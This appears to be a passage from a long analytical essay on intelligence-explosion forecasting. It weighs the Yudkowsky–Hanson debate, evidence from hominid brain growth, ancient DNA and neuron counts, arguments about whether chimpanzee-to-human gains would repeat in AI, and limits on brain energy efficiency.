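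Extending a trend can give a usable number while its causes stay the same, but it doesn't show when they are about to change, which is the weakness identified in the Lucas critique. Yudkowsky's approach is better at identifying what would change if AIs did the research, and in which direction. It can't yet give a rate, because nobody has measured the parts of his model. Häggström found Yudkowsky somewhat the more convincing of the two, but still considers his models incomparably less well tested than those of climate science. I would trust neither method alone for a date or a doubling time, and a causal model with measured parts would be better than both.

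### One project or the whole economy?

The choice of method also affects forecasts of who would benefit. Even if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, whether the leader pulls further ahead depends on how easily improvements spread. When Yudkowsky wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at 3, as China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. By contrast, early humans kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees, because genes for better brains couldn't cross from one species to the other.

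Yudkowsky describes two extremes.

| | One project pulls ahead | The whole economy advances together |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different to exchange improvements | Similar enough to trade code and algorithms |
| Projects | Few, and secretive | Many, which publish or sell their discoveries |
| Main source of progress | The AI's changes to itself | Other AIs and academic researchers |
| Effect of adding hardware | The AI remains a single system with coherent goals | The AI splits into parts with their own goals |
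| Runners-up | Fall behind, and the leader can shut them down | Catch up by importing knowledge |

These conditions needn't occur together. Projects might be secretive but numerous, or have similar designs but refuse to trade. In the 2008 debate, Hanson had listed similar factors, such as how much information leaks between competitors and whether quality depends on a few big choices or many small ones. He and Yudkowsky agreed on most of the list but differed over what AI would be like. Hanson noted that the first form of life seems to have wiped out every rival, whereas farming and industry spread to many competitors. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more in the later cases.

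High enough returns would favour a single project even if most of the other conditions worked against it. Yudkowsky imagines a trick that gives its discoverer superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology within five seconds, though he doesn't find this plausible. A rival is very unlikely to find the same trick in those five seconds, and the discoverer would have no reason to sell it, even for a billion dollars, because using it would be worth far more. The one exception he allows is that large minds might inevitably break up into quarrelling parts.

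The economists' equation shows the same effect in a milder form. Suppose two projects follow the same path without sharing anything, one a month behind the other, and the first doubling takes a month. If *r* is 2, the follower has completed only three doublings when the leader completes its tenth. The leader's software has improved about a thousandfold and the follower's eightfold. If *r* is 0.7, the leader's sixth doubling takes more than four months, so a month's lead soon amounts to less than a quarter of a doubling. The same lead therefore matters much more if progress is accelerating.

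A lesser reason Yudkowsky expected a single project was that AI designs in 2013 were so varied and incompatible. He granted Hanson that this might change. Open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing algorithms, which moved him "significantly" toward taking seriously a scenario in which AIs grow by sharing improvements. But that growth might still exclude people, since nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain.

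### Many small innovations

Hanson objects to the idea of a runaway project because he thinks most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users. He thought this was why Engelbart's team failed to take over anything. His essay for IEEE Spectrum extends the argument to the whole economy. A big gain in one part of a complex system usually improves the whole only a little, so systems with many parts tend to improve smoothly, and the world economy should improve most smoothly of all. But his own growth modes include sudden jumps. He accepts that a few extremely rare innovations change everything, so the dispute is about whether better AI design could be one of them.

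Hanson's response to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import”*, treats AI as the latest in a series of such transitions. He argues that faster change lets people live to see more powerful descendants with different values, and that it matters little whether those descendants are machines. The person who reposted it objected that one could also call a computer virus our descendant, and that Hanson needed to show that AIs resemble children in the ways that matter. As in the dispute over growth rates, the two sides disagree about which reference class AI belongs to, but here the disagreement concerns values.

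In *Conflicting Abstractions*, a post written after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson says people disagree over how fast a small project could grow because concepts from economics clash with concepts from computer practice. He thinks such clashes are useful clues, but that people tend to avoid them because people in each field protect its reputation and few know both fields. This may explain why the argument has lasted so long, but it isn't a reason to prefer his side.

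Hanson gave his reasons in *The Age of Em*. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces the passage, which compares the single-project scenario to "a super-villain comic book plot" and lists fifteen objections, each about a clause long. Several dispute the importance of grand design. Hanson writes that in sixty years of AI research, a system's overall architecture has made only a modest difference, and that progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware. He compares brains to cities, where having many capable parts matters more than the overall plan. He also thinks humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, which may not have required a much better brain. A reader commented that the works Hanson cites support his claims much less strongly than his confident wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

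In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson reduced the argument to three things he considers rare: very sudden technical advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. If these were independent, all three would very rarely occur together. But a commenter pointed out that the first two tend to occur together, since an AI able to improve itself would probably also advance quickly.

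It is also unclear from history how widely such an advance would spread. A reader of *Conflicting Abstractions* observed that no blacksmith invented industry and used it to take over the world, but that some countries gained a large advantage from it, and Europe more or less did take over the world. The precedent could therefore support either Hanson or Yudkowsky, depending on whether an AI project is more like a blacksmith or a continent.

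## What does the growth of hominid brains show about returns on better minds?

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence without intelligent guidance. The skulls of hominids (here, the human line since it split from the chimpanzee line) show how brains grew during that process. Yudkowsky draws one inference from how large the brains became and another from how long the growth took. Both count against the claim behind the fizzle scenario, that each step up in intelligence requires exponentially more investment than the last.

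### Why brains didn't shrink

The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, which could instead go to other uses, such as the immune system. If a little more energy added more fitness (expected contribution to later generations) in the immune system than in the brain, people with slightly smaller brains and stronger immune systems would leave more descendants, and the species would shift in that direction until the difference disappeared. In a species near equilibrium, the last unit of energy used by the brain should therefore add about as much fitness as the last unit used for anything else.

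Suppose a mutation improves the brain's wiring so that it does the same work on 19 percent of the body's energy. If further thinking brings little benefit, the brain should shrink. A person whose rooms are already bright enough will respond to more efficient light bulbs by spending less on lighting, and a hominid who can already outwit deer may gain nothing from getting better at it.

The brain could also shrink because one part of it is hard to scale up. Yudkowsky illustrates this with hot dogs and buns. Each bun takes one unit of effort, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, and so on, so nine hot dogs with buns take 45 + 9 = 54 units. Even if buns become free, 54 units aren't enough for a tenth hot dog, because ten hot dogs take 55.

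Hominid brains grew instead. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, people may spend more on it in total because each unit of electricity produces more light. Yudkowsky concludes that better thinking must have kept adding to fitness, and that extra brain tissue must have kept adding to thinking. He puts the growth at about fourfold, which is slightly high. *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* gives average volumes of 1,350 cubic centimetres (cc) for humans and 385 for chimpanzees, a ratio of 3.5. The increase since *Australopithecus*, an early hominid with a brain slightly larger than a chimpanzee's, is about threefold. These differences don't affect his argument.

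This evidence gives only a direction, though. In the post that released his report, Yudkowsky warned against reading the growth as direct evidence of "an intelligence scaling factor from brain size". If enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner, because selection can change the size of an organ quickly. But the improvement didn't take a brain a hundred times as large, which counts against the view that steady gains in intelligence always need exponentially more hardware.

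### Other ways to pay for a larger brain

The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that better wiring caused the growth, because more food could also have caused it. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that the estimated energy use per neuron varies by only 40 percent across six species of rodents and primates, so a brain with twice as many neurons uses roughly twice as much energy. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a shortage of energy keeps the brains of other great apes from growing, and that human ancestors may have overcome it. If they did so by obtaining more food, their brains could have grown with no change in design. This would still be evidence against very steep diminishing returns, since the extra energy could have gone to other organs, but it would not show that better algorithms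 raise the value of more hardware.

The simulation in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) shows how brains might grow without their neurons becoming more efficient. Each simulated female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain lets her learn skills for obtaining food, which provides energy for further growth. Adult brains grow from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms over the simulated evolution if individuals have to get more of their food by solving problems alone and if the returns on learning go from strongly to weakly diminishing. With weakly diminishing returns, even a skilled forager gains a good deal by learning more. González-Forero suggests that culture could cause this change in returns by giving people more to learn from one another.

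The main finding is that brains grow in this model with no direct selection for brain size. This does little to undermine arguments about the fitness returns on larger brains, because it follows largely from how the model defines fitness. Survival is constant and fertility depends only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, so nothing else can affect fitness directly. A larger brain can still raise fitness indirectly by bringing in energy. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) reports that, when indirect effects are counted, larger brains typically raise fitness early in the simulation and slightly lower it near the end.

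The model therefore supports part of the Jevons argument, since human-sized brains evolve in it only when the returns on skill diminish weakly. But it can't show how much smarter a larger brain makes its owner, because its assumptions already imply that an adult's skill is proportional to brain mass. The simulated path to *Homo sapiens* matches the fossils fairly well, but simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size much too early, and simulated *Homo habilis* brains fluctuate between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before stabilizing. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles say that a single model offers only a "relatively uncertain answer".

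### More brain, more thought, more children

A larger brain raises fitness only if it improves thinking and the improved thinking leads to more surviving descendants. Extreme intelligence doesn't guarantee many children; John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's standard example of it, had only one. The fossil record mostly reflects both effects combined, but an AI that improves itself depends on the gain in thinking.

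Some evidence suggests that the combined return eventually fell. Difficult childbirth may have limited human head size, but some people with unusually large heads were born to mothers who survived. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than living people. Yudkowsky infers that selection for larger brains has not been strong in very recent evolution. Either better thinking stopped adding much to fitness, or more brain tissue stopped adding much to thinking, but we can't tell which from skulls.

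Comparing living people doesn't settle the matter either. Brain size correlates at about 0.3 with measured IQ, but childhood nutrition and resistance to parasites could affect both. Some healthy people have brains 25 percent larger than average, so a 25 percent increase doesn't produce superintelligence by itself. Von Neumann was far more than twice as productive as an average scientist, apparently with a brain nowhere near twice as large, so differences in ability this large must come mostly from something other than size.

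### Three fossils and five million years

The second inference concerns time. Yudkowsky counts 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If each equal step in intelligence needed ten times as much evolution as the last, the change to *Homo sapiens* would have taken about 32 million years.

The obvious objection is that biologists didn't place these three names at equal distances on a scale of intelligence. Yudkowsky answers that tools, campfires and the throat shapes needed for speech look as if they improved at a steady or slightly increasing pace, but he admits that this is hand-waving. Brain volume can be measured, but whether its growth slowed down or sped up depends on which *Homo erectus* fossil is used. If *Australopithecus* had 450 cc, a third of the human figure, and *Homo erectus* had 1,000 cc, which is common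 among its Asian skulls, brains grew by about 28 percent per million years in the first interval and 18 percent in the second. If *Homo erectus* had 700 cc, near or slightly below the bottom of the Asian range, the figures are 15 percent and 44 percent.

The dates are also rough. González-Forero puts the start of the expansion at four million years ago, which would shorten the first interval to 2.2 million years. With that date and the larger *Homo erectus* brain size, growth slows by a factor of about two. None of these choices gives a slowdown close to tenfold.

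Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) later analysed a much larger sample, 285 skulls from about seven million years, in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. They wanted to separate growth within each species from differences between species, while allowing for body size. Because the dates, family relationships and body weights are uncertain, they ran each analysis 1,000 times with different plausible values. Relative brain size increased within species, and it tended to increase faster in species that lived later (a correlation of 0.74). They measured growth in percentage terms, so larger starting sizes don't explain the speed-up.

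The result makes the three named fossils look even more arbitrary, since much of the growth happened within species. The body weights are a weak point because no estimate existed for 184 of the 285 individuals, so the team drew weights at random from the known range for each species. This could obscure a link between brain and body size within a species, although another way of filling the gaps gave essentially the same results.

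*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also found that relative brain size grew at an accelerating rate. Not everyone sees such a smooth curve. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen earlier studies and found four phases in absolute brain volume:

| Years before present | Brain volume |
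|---|---|
| 3.2 to 2.0 million | Little change |
| 2.0 to 1.5 million | Growth |
| 1.5 to 0.7 million | Little change |
| 0.7 million to 10,000 | Growth |

If this is right, a straight line through three fossils leaves out two very long pauses. A pause of 800,000 years followed by renewed growth is hard to explain with a fixed difficulty curve, so conditions such as diet, climate or competition probably changed too. The typical change from one generation to the next was 0.15 standard deviations, almost the same as biologists find in living animals. Most of these changes must have cancelled out, or brains would have grown enormously in a few thousand years. The 0.15 figure gives little support to the idea that human brains evolved extraordinarily fast, which *Evolving a Field* describes as a widespread intuition.

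Yudkowsky also argues from the absence of rivals to humans. If each advance had taken much more evolution than the last, species behind the leader should have had time to catch up. Chimpanzees might have developed a simple form of language while humans were slowly evolving complex grammar. He contrasts intelligence with poison. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has become so much more poisonous than the others that it dominates them all. Neanderthals complicate this argument, since they had brains at least as large as ours and were nearly equal competitors. But they shared most of the human line's history, so they didn't catch up from far behind. A special advantage from language or culture could also have put one species ahead, in which case its lead would be weak evidence about the returns on ordinary improvements.

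### How small can a useful mutation be?

Most beneficial mutations disappear by chance while only a few individuals carry them. Suppose carriers leave on average 1 + *s* times as many offspring as others do. The probability that a new mutation eventually spreads to the whole population is then about 2*s*. If it does spread, the average time it takes is

generations to fixation = 2 ln(*N*) / *s*

where *N* is the size of the population and ln is the natural logarithm. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a blog post from 2007, Yudkowsky works out an example with an advantage of 3 percent and a population of 500,000. The logarithm of 500,000 is about 13.12, and twice that divided by 0.03 is about 875 generations. The mutation has a 6 percent chance of spreading at all. (A comment on *[SEQ RERUN] Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives a more exact formula, which makes it 5.8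 percent.)

Smaller advantages do much worse. The last column assumes 25 years per generation.

| Advantage, *s* | Chance of spreading | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 220,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2.2 million |
| 0.003% | 0.006% | 875,000 | 22 million |

Yudkowsky uses the formulas to set a lower limit on returns. If improvements to the hominid brain had become steadily less valuable, they would eventually have stopped spreading, and the brain would have stopped evolving. It kept evolving, so each improvement must still have been worth a fair amount.

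The formulas rule out a collapse in the fitness value of each improvement, unless the supply of useful mutations increased enormously at the same time. The spread times in the table would allow a large fall, because an advantage a hundred times smaller than 3 percent can still spread within 2.2 million years, and many mutations can spread at once. But if useful mutations arise at a constant rate, halving the advantage of each one halves both the number that succeed and the gain from each success, so fitness rises only a quarter as fast. A hundredfold fall in the advantage would slow the gains ten-thousandfold, and the record shows no such slowdown.

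### Stronger selection and inflated prizes

But the limit applies only to fitness. The advantage *s* depends on how much a mutation improves thinking and how much that improvement helps survival and reproduction. Suppose later mutations improved thinking by only a tenth as much as earlier ones, but a given improvement helped ten times as much in competition for mates. Then *s* would still be 3 percent and the mutations would spread as fast as before, even though the cognitive return had fallen tenfold.

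Selection on brains probably intensified. Yudkowsky points out that competition between humans is much more likely to depend on brains than competition between scorpions, where armour matters more. The last million years may therefore contain far more selection for intelligence than the million before, which would make elapsed time a poor measure of total selection. He considers the possibility that selection on brains became a thousand times as strong after *Homo erectus*.

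One of Yudkowsky's replies is that evolution can turn only a limited amount of selection pressure into new design. If mutation B helps only those who already have mutation A, it can't spread until A is common, and a mutation C that needs both can't spread until B is common too. Stronger selection can speed up each of these steps and improve many independent traits at once, but complex machinery still has to evolve in sequence. Yudkowsky thinks this is why the human brain still looks much like a larger chimpanzee brain after a few hundred thousand generations.

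He also argues that intense selection should have produced a great deal of improvement, and therefore a large gap in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees. He thinks the apparent speed-up in brain growth could reflect steady returns on increasing selection. Püschel and colleagues also interpret their results as a sign that selection for larger brains varied in strength between species and periods. The acceleration they found therefore isn't good evidence that improvements became easier to find.

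Yudkowsky accepts that exaggerated rewards could hide diminishing returns. In runaway sexual selection, everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly smarter than the rest, so a tiny difference in ability can lead to a large difference in number of offspring. An AI working on protein folding gets no such disproportionate reward for being slightly smarter than its rivals. Hominid brain growth is therefore weaker evidence about cognitive reinvestment the more such competition explains it.

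The evidence on this point is thin. In González-Forero's model, rivalry between individuals can set off an arms race in brain size, but it doesn't produce stable human-sized brains because they require too much energy. The model best matches *Homo sapiens* when people get food by solving problems alone 60 percent of the time, cooperating 30 percent, and competing in groups 10 percent. But it can't test runaway sexual selection, because its population consists of females who reproduce by cloning. The possibility of inflated rewards remains the most serious gap in the pace argument.

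### Counting neurons

Brain volume isn't a reliable measure of hardware. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found that an African elephant's brain is about three times the size of a human's and has three times as many neurons, 257 billion. But 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, which leaves only about 6 billion in the rest of the brain.

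Brain size is more informative among primates. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons, and the expected ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain. But its total number of neurons stands out. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reviews counts that give humans about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans, and reports the suggestion that human cognitive abilities may simply reflect this larger number.

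This suggestion conflicts with Yudkowsky's view that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is algorithmic. His explanation of why brains grew requires large improvements in wiring, but he also stresses how little the brain's overall design changed. Both could be true if many small changes added up, but cell counts can't confirm that, because two brains with the same number of neurons can be wired differently.

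If neuron numbers explain most of the human advantage, then roughly tripling the hardware produced a very large gain, and an AI might achieve something similar by renting more servers. If wiring explains most of it, the record is evidence about returns on better design, and much weaker evidence about returns on more hardware. Fossils alone can't show which mattered more, because skulls preserve a brain's size and outer shape but not its circuits.

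### Selection in ancient DNA

DNA from ancient skeletons gives a more direct view of selection, but only for the most recent part of human evolution. Akbari, Perry and colleagues studied 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026). They looked for genetic variants that became steadily more or less common, after allowing for migration and chance. For complex traits they used polygenic scores, which add up many variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with the trait in people today.

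The score that predicts results on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, and most of that rise happened more than 2,000 years ago. The score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. The team found a similar trend for schooling when they used associations measured in East Asians, so migration within Europe is unlikely to have produced the result. They found no sign of selection on the score for brain volume.

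These scores may not measure what selection acted on. There are no intelligence test results from the Bronze Age, and many of the variants also affect traits related to diabetes. The team separated the schooling score into cognitive and non-cognitive parts and found that both had risen, but couldn't tell which mattered more.

Other genetic studies disagree on when the increase began. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* examined 3,244 people who lived between 18,775 and 150 years ago. It also found a rising genetic score for general cognition, while a score based on fast-changing genome regions linked to language stayed flat. But *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* reports that genetic factors related to cognition stagnated or declined slightly before farming began. *Enrichment of genetic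 markers of recent human evolution* found weak evidence that variants linked to cognition are more common in genome regions that selection may have changed since the much earlier split from Neanderthals.

Taken at face value, the increase supports the view that selection varied greatly in strength, so the length of a period is a poor measure of how much selection occurred in it. A rise of 0.74 standard deviations every ten thousand years would add up to 74 standard deviations in a million years, which is absurd. Akbari and colleagues also conclude that the selection they measured can't have been going on unchanged since much earlier times, because populations would then differ far more than they do.

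The results also weaken the arithmetic about single mutations. The formulas describe a new mutation with a constant advantage that spreads to everyone, and earlier work cited by Akbari and colleagues shows that this has been rare in human evolution. The variants with clear individual evidence of selection had a median advantage of 0.86 percent, but they were not concentrated among variants affecting the mind. Selection on the cognitive scores was spread across so much of the genome that the team had to remove between 449 and 1,056 regions before the signals disappeared. When selection slightly shifts hundreds of existing variants, none has to spread to everyone, and each can have a tiny effect. The trait as a whole still has to improve fitness, so returns can't fall to zero, but the formulas no longer set a minimum for each improvement.

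The absence of selection on brain volume also fits poorly with using brain size to measure progress. According to González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, human brains have shrunk somewhat in the past ten thousand years, roughly the period when the cognitive scores rose. This looks like the efficient light bulbs example, with better wiring leading to a smaller brain because further thinking isn't worth the resources it takes. Yudkowsky had allowed that this might describe very recent history. The genetic evidence doesn't confirm it, though, since selection for brains that need fewer resources would probably have lowered the score for brain volume.

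### From the skulls to a value of *r*

To get from this record to an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky imagines the same difficulty curve with the mind itself doing the work in place of natural selection. If ability rises in proportion to the total work done so far, *r* is exactly one, and the mind's ability grows exponentially. (Whether an engineer would face the same difficulty curve as natural selection is a separate question.)

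The evidence rules out extreme views. Hominid brains didn't need a hundredfold increase in size, and nothing suggests that later improvements took ten times as long as earlier ones. But a modest decline in returns would be almost impossible to detect. Suppose ability tripled in two equal steps under steady selection. With an *r* of one, both steps take the same time. With an *r* of 0.7, the second takes only 25 percent longer, and with an *r* of 0.5, 67 percent longer. Changes in the strength of selection, or a different choice of *Homo erectus* skull, could easily hide differences of that size. The record therefore can't show whether an AI's improvements would come faster and faster or each doubling would take longer than the last.

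## Would gains like those from chimpanzee to human repeat in AI?

Better brains may explain only part of why humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't. There are also far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can tell one another what they have learned. Yudkowsky compares dividing up the credit to working out how each part of an investment portfolio performed when the whole returned 20 percent last year. The better the shares did, the worse the bonds must have done. Similarly, the more of the human lead we attribute to population size and writing, the less remains for larger brains and better algorithms. That would weaken the case that an AI could gain as much again by improving its own design.

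### Gains that happen only once

One objection is that language was a one-time gain. Once people could pass on what they knew, knowledge accumulated over generations, and no later improvement to the brain can start that process a second time. Yudkowsky, who argues both sides over several rounds, first replies that communication wasn't enough by itself. If chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. The objector can accept this and still hold that the gain won't repeat, because humans already have both the brains and the language.

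Yudkowsky then suggests that humans may be only 1 percent of the way over the threshold. Nobody can copy a complete skill into another person's head or make a thousand Einsteins who share their thoughts, but AIs could do both. Still, improving something may add much less than having it at all. A thousand beings who pass on 1 percent of what they learn might outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing, while a thousand who pass on everything might lose to a hundred million who pass on 1 percent. Against this, he points to the printing press. If speech had already brought most of the gain, printing should have added little, yet the industrial revolution came after it. (About three centuries after it, though, and with many other causes.)

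Some research on copying supports the view that better transmission keeps producing gains. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how long a skill survives as one person copies it from another. If each copy succeeds 95 percent of the time instead of 90, the expected chain is twice as long. By the same arithmetic, a success rate of 99.9 percent makes the chain a hundred times as long as at 90, and software can be copied more reliably than that. But a longer chain only preserves a skill, so someone still has to improve it.

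In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human success mostly to culture. One of his cases is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in the Australian interior in 1861, in a region where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that Aboriginal people also ate, but didn't prepare it in the way that makes it safe. The case shows how much inherited knowledge helps people with the same kind of brain. An AI that has already learned from most of what humans have written is closer to a different situation, in which a better brain works with the same knowledge, and the case doesn't show how much that would help.

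A different version of the objection, the "General Intelligence Theorem" in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, is that a human-level mind can think about anything thinkable, so there is nothing further to gain. This resembles the result in computer science that one universal computer can simulate any other. Yudkowsky finds this version much weaker. Someone who can't grasp linear algebra could, with unlimited time and paper, work through a simulation of John von Neumann by hand and still not understand linear algebra. An immortal mouse would also meet this standard of generality. He also thinks we can already see a further threshold, a mind that rewrites its own code to represent each new problem in a suitable way.

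The objector could instead argue that human-level thought is enough to find every technology worth having. Yudkowsky admits that people seem able to understand all the future technologies they can imagine. This is weak evidence, because people may be unable to imagine technologies they couldn't understand.

His general answer is that every gain happens only once. Nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but other inventions followed. He readily believes that human ancestors crossed important thresholds, but doubts that such a young species has already crossed all of them. It would be a coincidence if the thresholds ran out exactly at the human level. But the objection could hold even if more thresholds remain. If each one takes much more work to reach than the last, an AI could keep crossing them and still fall further behind the pace needed for an explosion.

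### What natural selection rewarded

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) gave another reason not to expect the jump from chimpanzees to humans to repeat. Natural selection wasn't favouring chimpanzees that could design technology, do science or build up a culture, so there may have been simple changes that would have made them much better at these things but weren't selected for over millions of years. When such abilities began to affect survival, they could improve very quickly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful all along, so Christiano expects usefulness to increase without a comparable jump.

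This argument is about how sudden progress would be, and progress can accelerate without jumps. Christiano's "slow" takeoff requires only that world output double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Either doubling would be far faster than any in economic history.

Ngo considers three reasons why other animals lack advanced culture and very roughly estimates the chance that each is the main one. He gives 45 percent to the reason that best fits Christiano's account, which is that selection didn't directly favour the necessary skills. A speaker gains nothing without a listener, and listeners have to worry about lies. He gives 40 percent to culture not being much use to animals with less general ability, and 15 percent to cultural skills being too complex for them to acquire. In either of the last two cases, an ability can become valuable or attainable quite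 abruptly once other abilities are in place, and the same could happen in AI.

He also doubts that developers will notice every simple improvement. For example, the field largely gave up on neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about their limitations. Developers may also reward whatever they can measure most easily and get abilities they didn't intend, which would make AI development more like natural selection than Christiano suggests. If they find an important idea late, when computing power is plentiful, the jump could be larger than if they had found it early.

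Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the question in writing in 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that progress should look at least somewhat different when people are deliberately trying to make AI more general. But he argued that natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes to an existing animal, and humans still became able to handle many unfamiliar subjects at once, from chemistry to nuclear engineering. He concluded that some small change in design must bring a very wide range of abilities. He complained that Christiano had explained why evolution differs from engineering and then assumed that engineering would progress smoothly.

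Yudkowsky is right that AI's history differing from evolution's isn't evidence that AI progress will be smooth. But his argument shows only that a design change like the one from chimpanzee to human is possible, not that researchers will find it before many lesser improvements have made AI useful. The change in humans may have been whatever let them accumulate culture, in which case AIs trained on human writing may already have much of the benefit.

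### Learning that dies with the learner

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, made a similar argument using figures for how fast brains learn. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden and very broad jump in an AI's abilities. People who expect one often cite humans, whose civilization developed in very little time by evolutionary standards.

Pope attributes the jump from chimpanzee to human to culture, which lets humans pass on some of what they learn. In most animals, everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the species' genes once. Even if only one ten-thousandth of those updates survives, culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

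AI developers don't waste learning on anything like this scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. They usually start each new model from scratch, but Pope points out that each uses several times as much computing power as the last. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only a ninth as much as the newest, so keeping what they learned would not produce a jump like the human one. Researchers have also tried methods that run one learning process inside another. One of these used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner process, and later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of it.

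The figure of 100,000 is shakier than the rest of the argument because it depends on counting one update in a brain as about equal to one round of genetic selection, and nobody knows how to compare them. Pope's account also doesn't explain why culture took off only in humans. Chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching each other, so some of what they learn outlives them, but their techniques hardly accumulate. Something about human brains must have made the difference, so the question of how much a better brain is worth remains open.

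Pope concludes that forecasters shouldn't use evolution to predict the pace of AI development, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this "quite a leap". That seems fair, since we could make hardly any arguments from past cases if we had to discard every comparison whose mechanism differs from the case at hand. Pope's narrower point still holds, though. Anyone who cites the human jump as a precedent needs to say what the AI equivalent of all that lost learning would be.

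Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because he thinks AIs might contribute to AI research, or gather new training data for themselves much faster than people could. The first of these is cognitive reinvestment. He says humans have never been able to change their own brain architecture, so the human record contains no example of this loop. He expects cognitive reinvestment to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did, but that judgement has to rest on evidence from AI research.

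### How much room is there above us?

Large gains can continue only if human minds are well short of the best possible. Yudkowsky thinks psychology makes this fairly obvious. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. They also tend to fail the Wason selection task, a short logic puzzle about which cards to turn over, despite having around a hundred trillion connections between their neurons. Human brains evolved largely for dealing with other humans, and he finds it remarkable that they can program computers at all. He also knows of no reason why minds should become much harder to improve just above the level humans happen to have reached.

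A commenter on *Brain Efficiency*, an essay by the AI researcher Jacob Cannell, gave a further reason. The first species able to build a technological civilization would do so almost as soon as it could. Humans should therefore have close to the minimum ability needed, so their abilities are weak evidence of the maximum.

Cannell's essay, published in 2022, argues that there is much less room in the brain's hardware. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that the brain was about a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. The relevant law, the Landauer limit, is that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

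*kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 0.02 electronvolts. Cannell argues that an ordinary computer needs around fifty times as much to switch a bit reliably, and that sending signals along wires uses more again. He estimates that the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and its synapses a similar amount. The brain runs on about 10 watts, so he puts it within roughly a factor of ten of the limit. He thinks brains are slow for the same reason. A brain running a thousand times as fast would use about 10 kilowatts.

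*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that the limits Cannell describes are limits on known engineering. In principle, a computer can recover most of the energy that represents a bit, and there is no minimum energy needed to move one. Cannell answered that he meant only conventional computers, the kind people can build now and for the foreseeable future. He thereby concedes the point about physics, but the engineering limits still restrict what an AI could do quickly with existing chips.

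Outside opinion is also divided. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert notes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit, and expects this to be far from the theoretical optimum. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better*, however, reports that axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, may already be about as small as they can get. These claims are compatible, because a component can be as small as its design allows and still use far more energy than physics requires.

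If Cannell is right, an AI as efficient as a brain could double its energy efficiency about three more times on conventional hardware. Room for a millionfold improvement would allow twenty doublings. The difference matters more for how long an intelligence explosion could last than for whether one could begin, since energy is a small part of the cost of thinking. Cannell says that human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they use. He also estimates that about a thousand of the graphics processors of the time could run a thousand copies of a brain-sized model, at a kilowatt each, if people knew how the brain learns. Another commenter pointed out that birds use energy very efficiently, but a plane gets from New York to London sooner.

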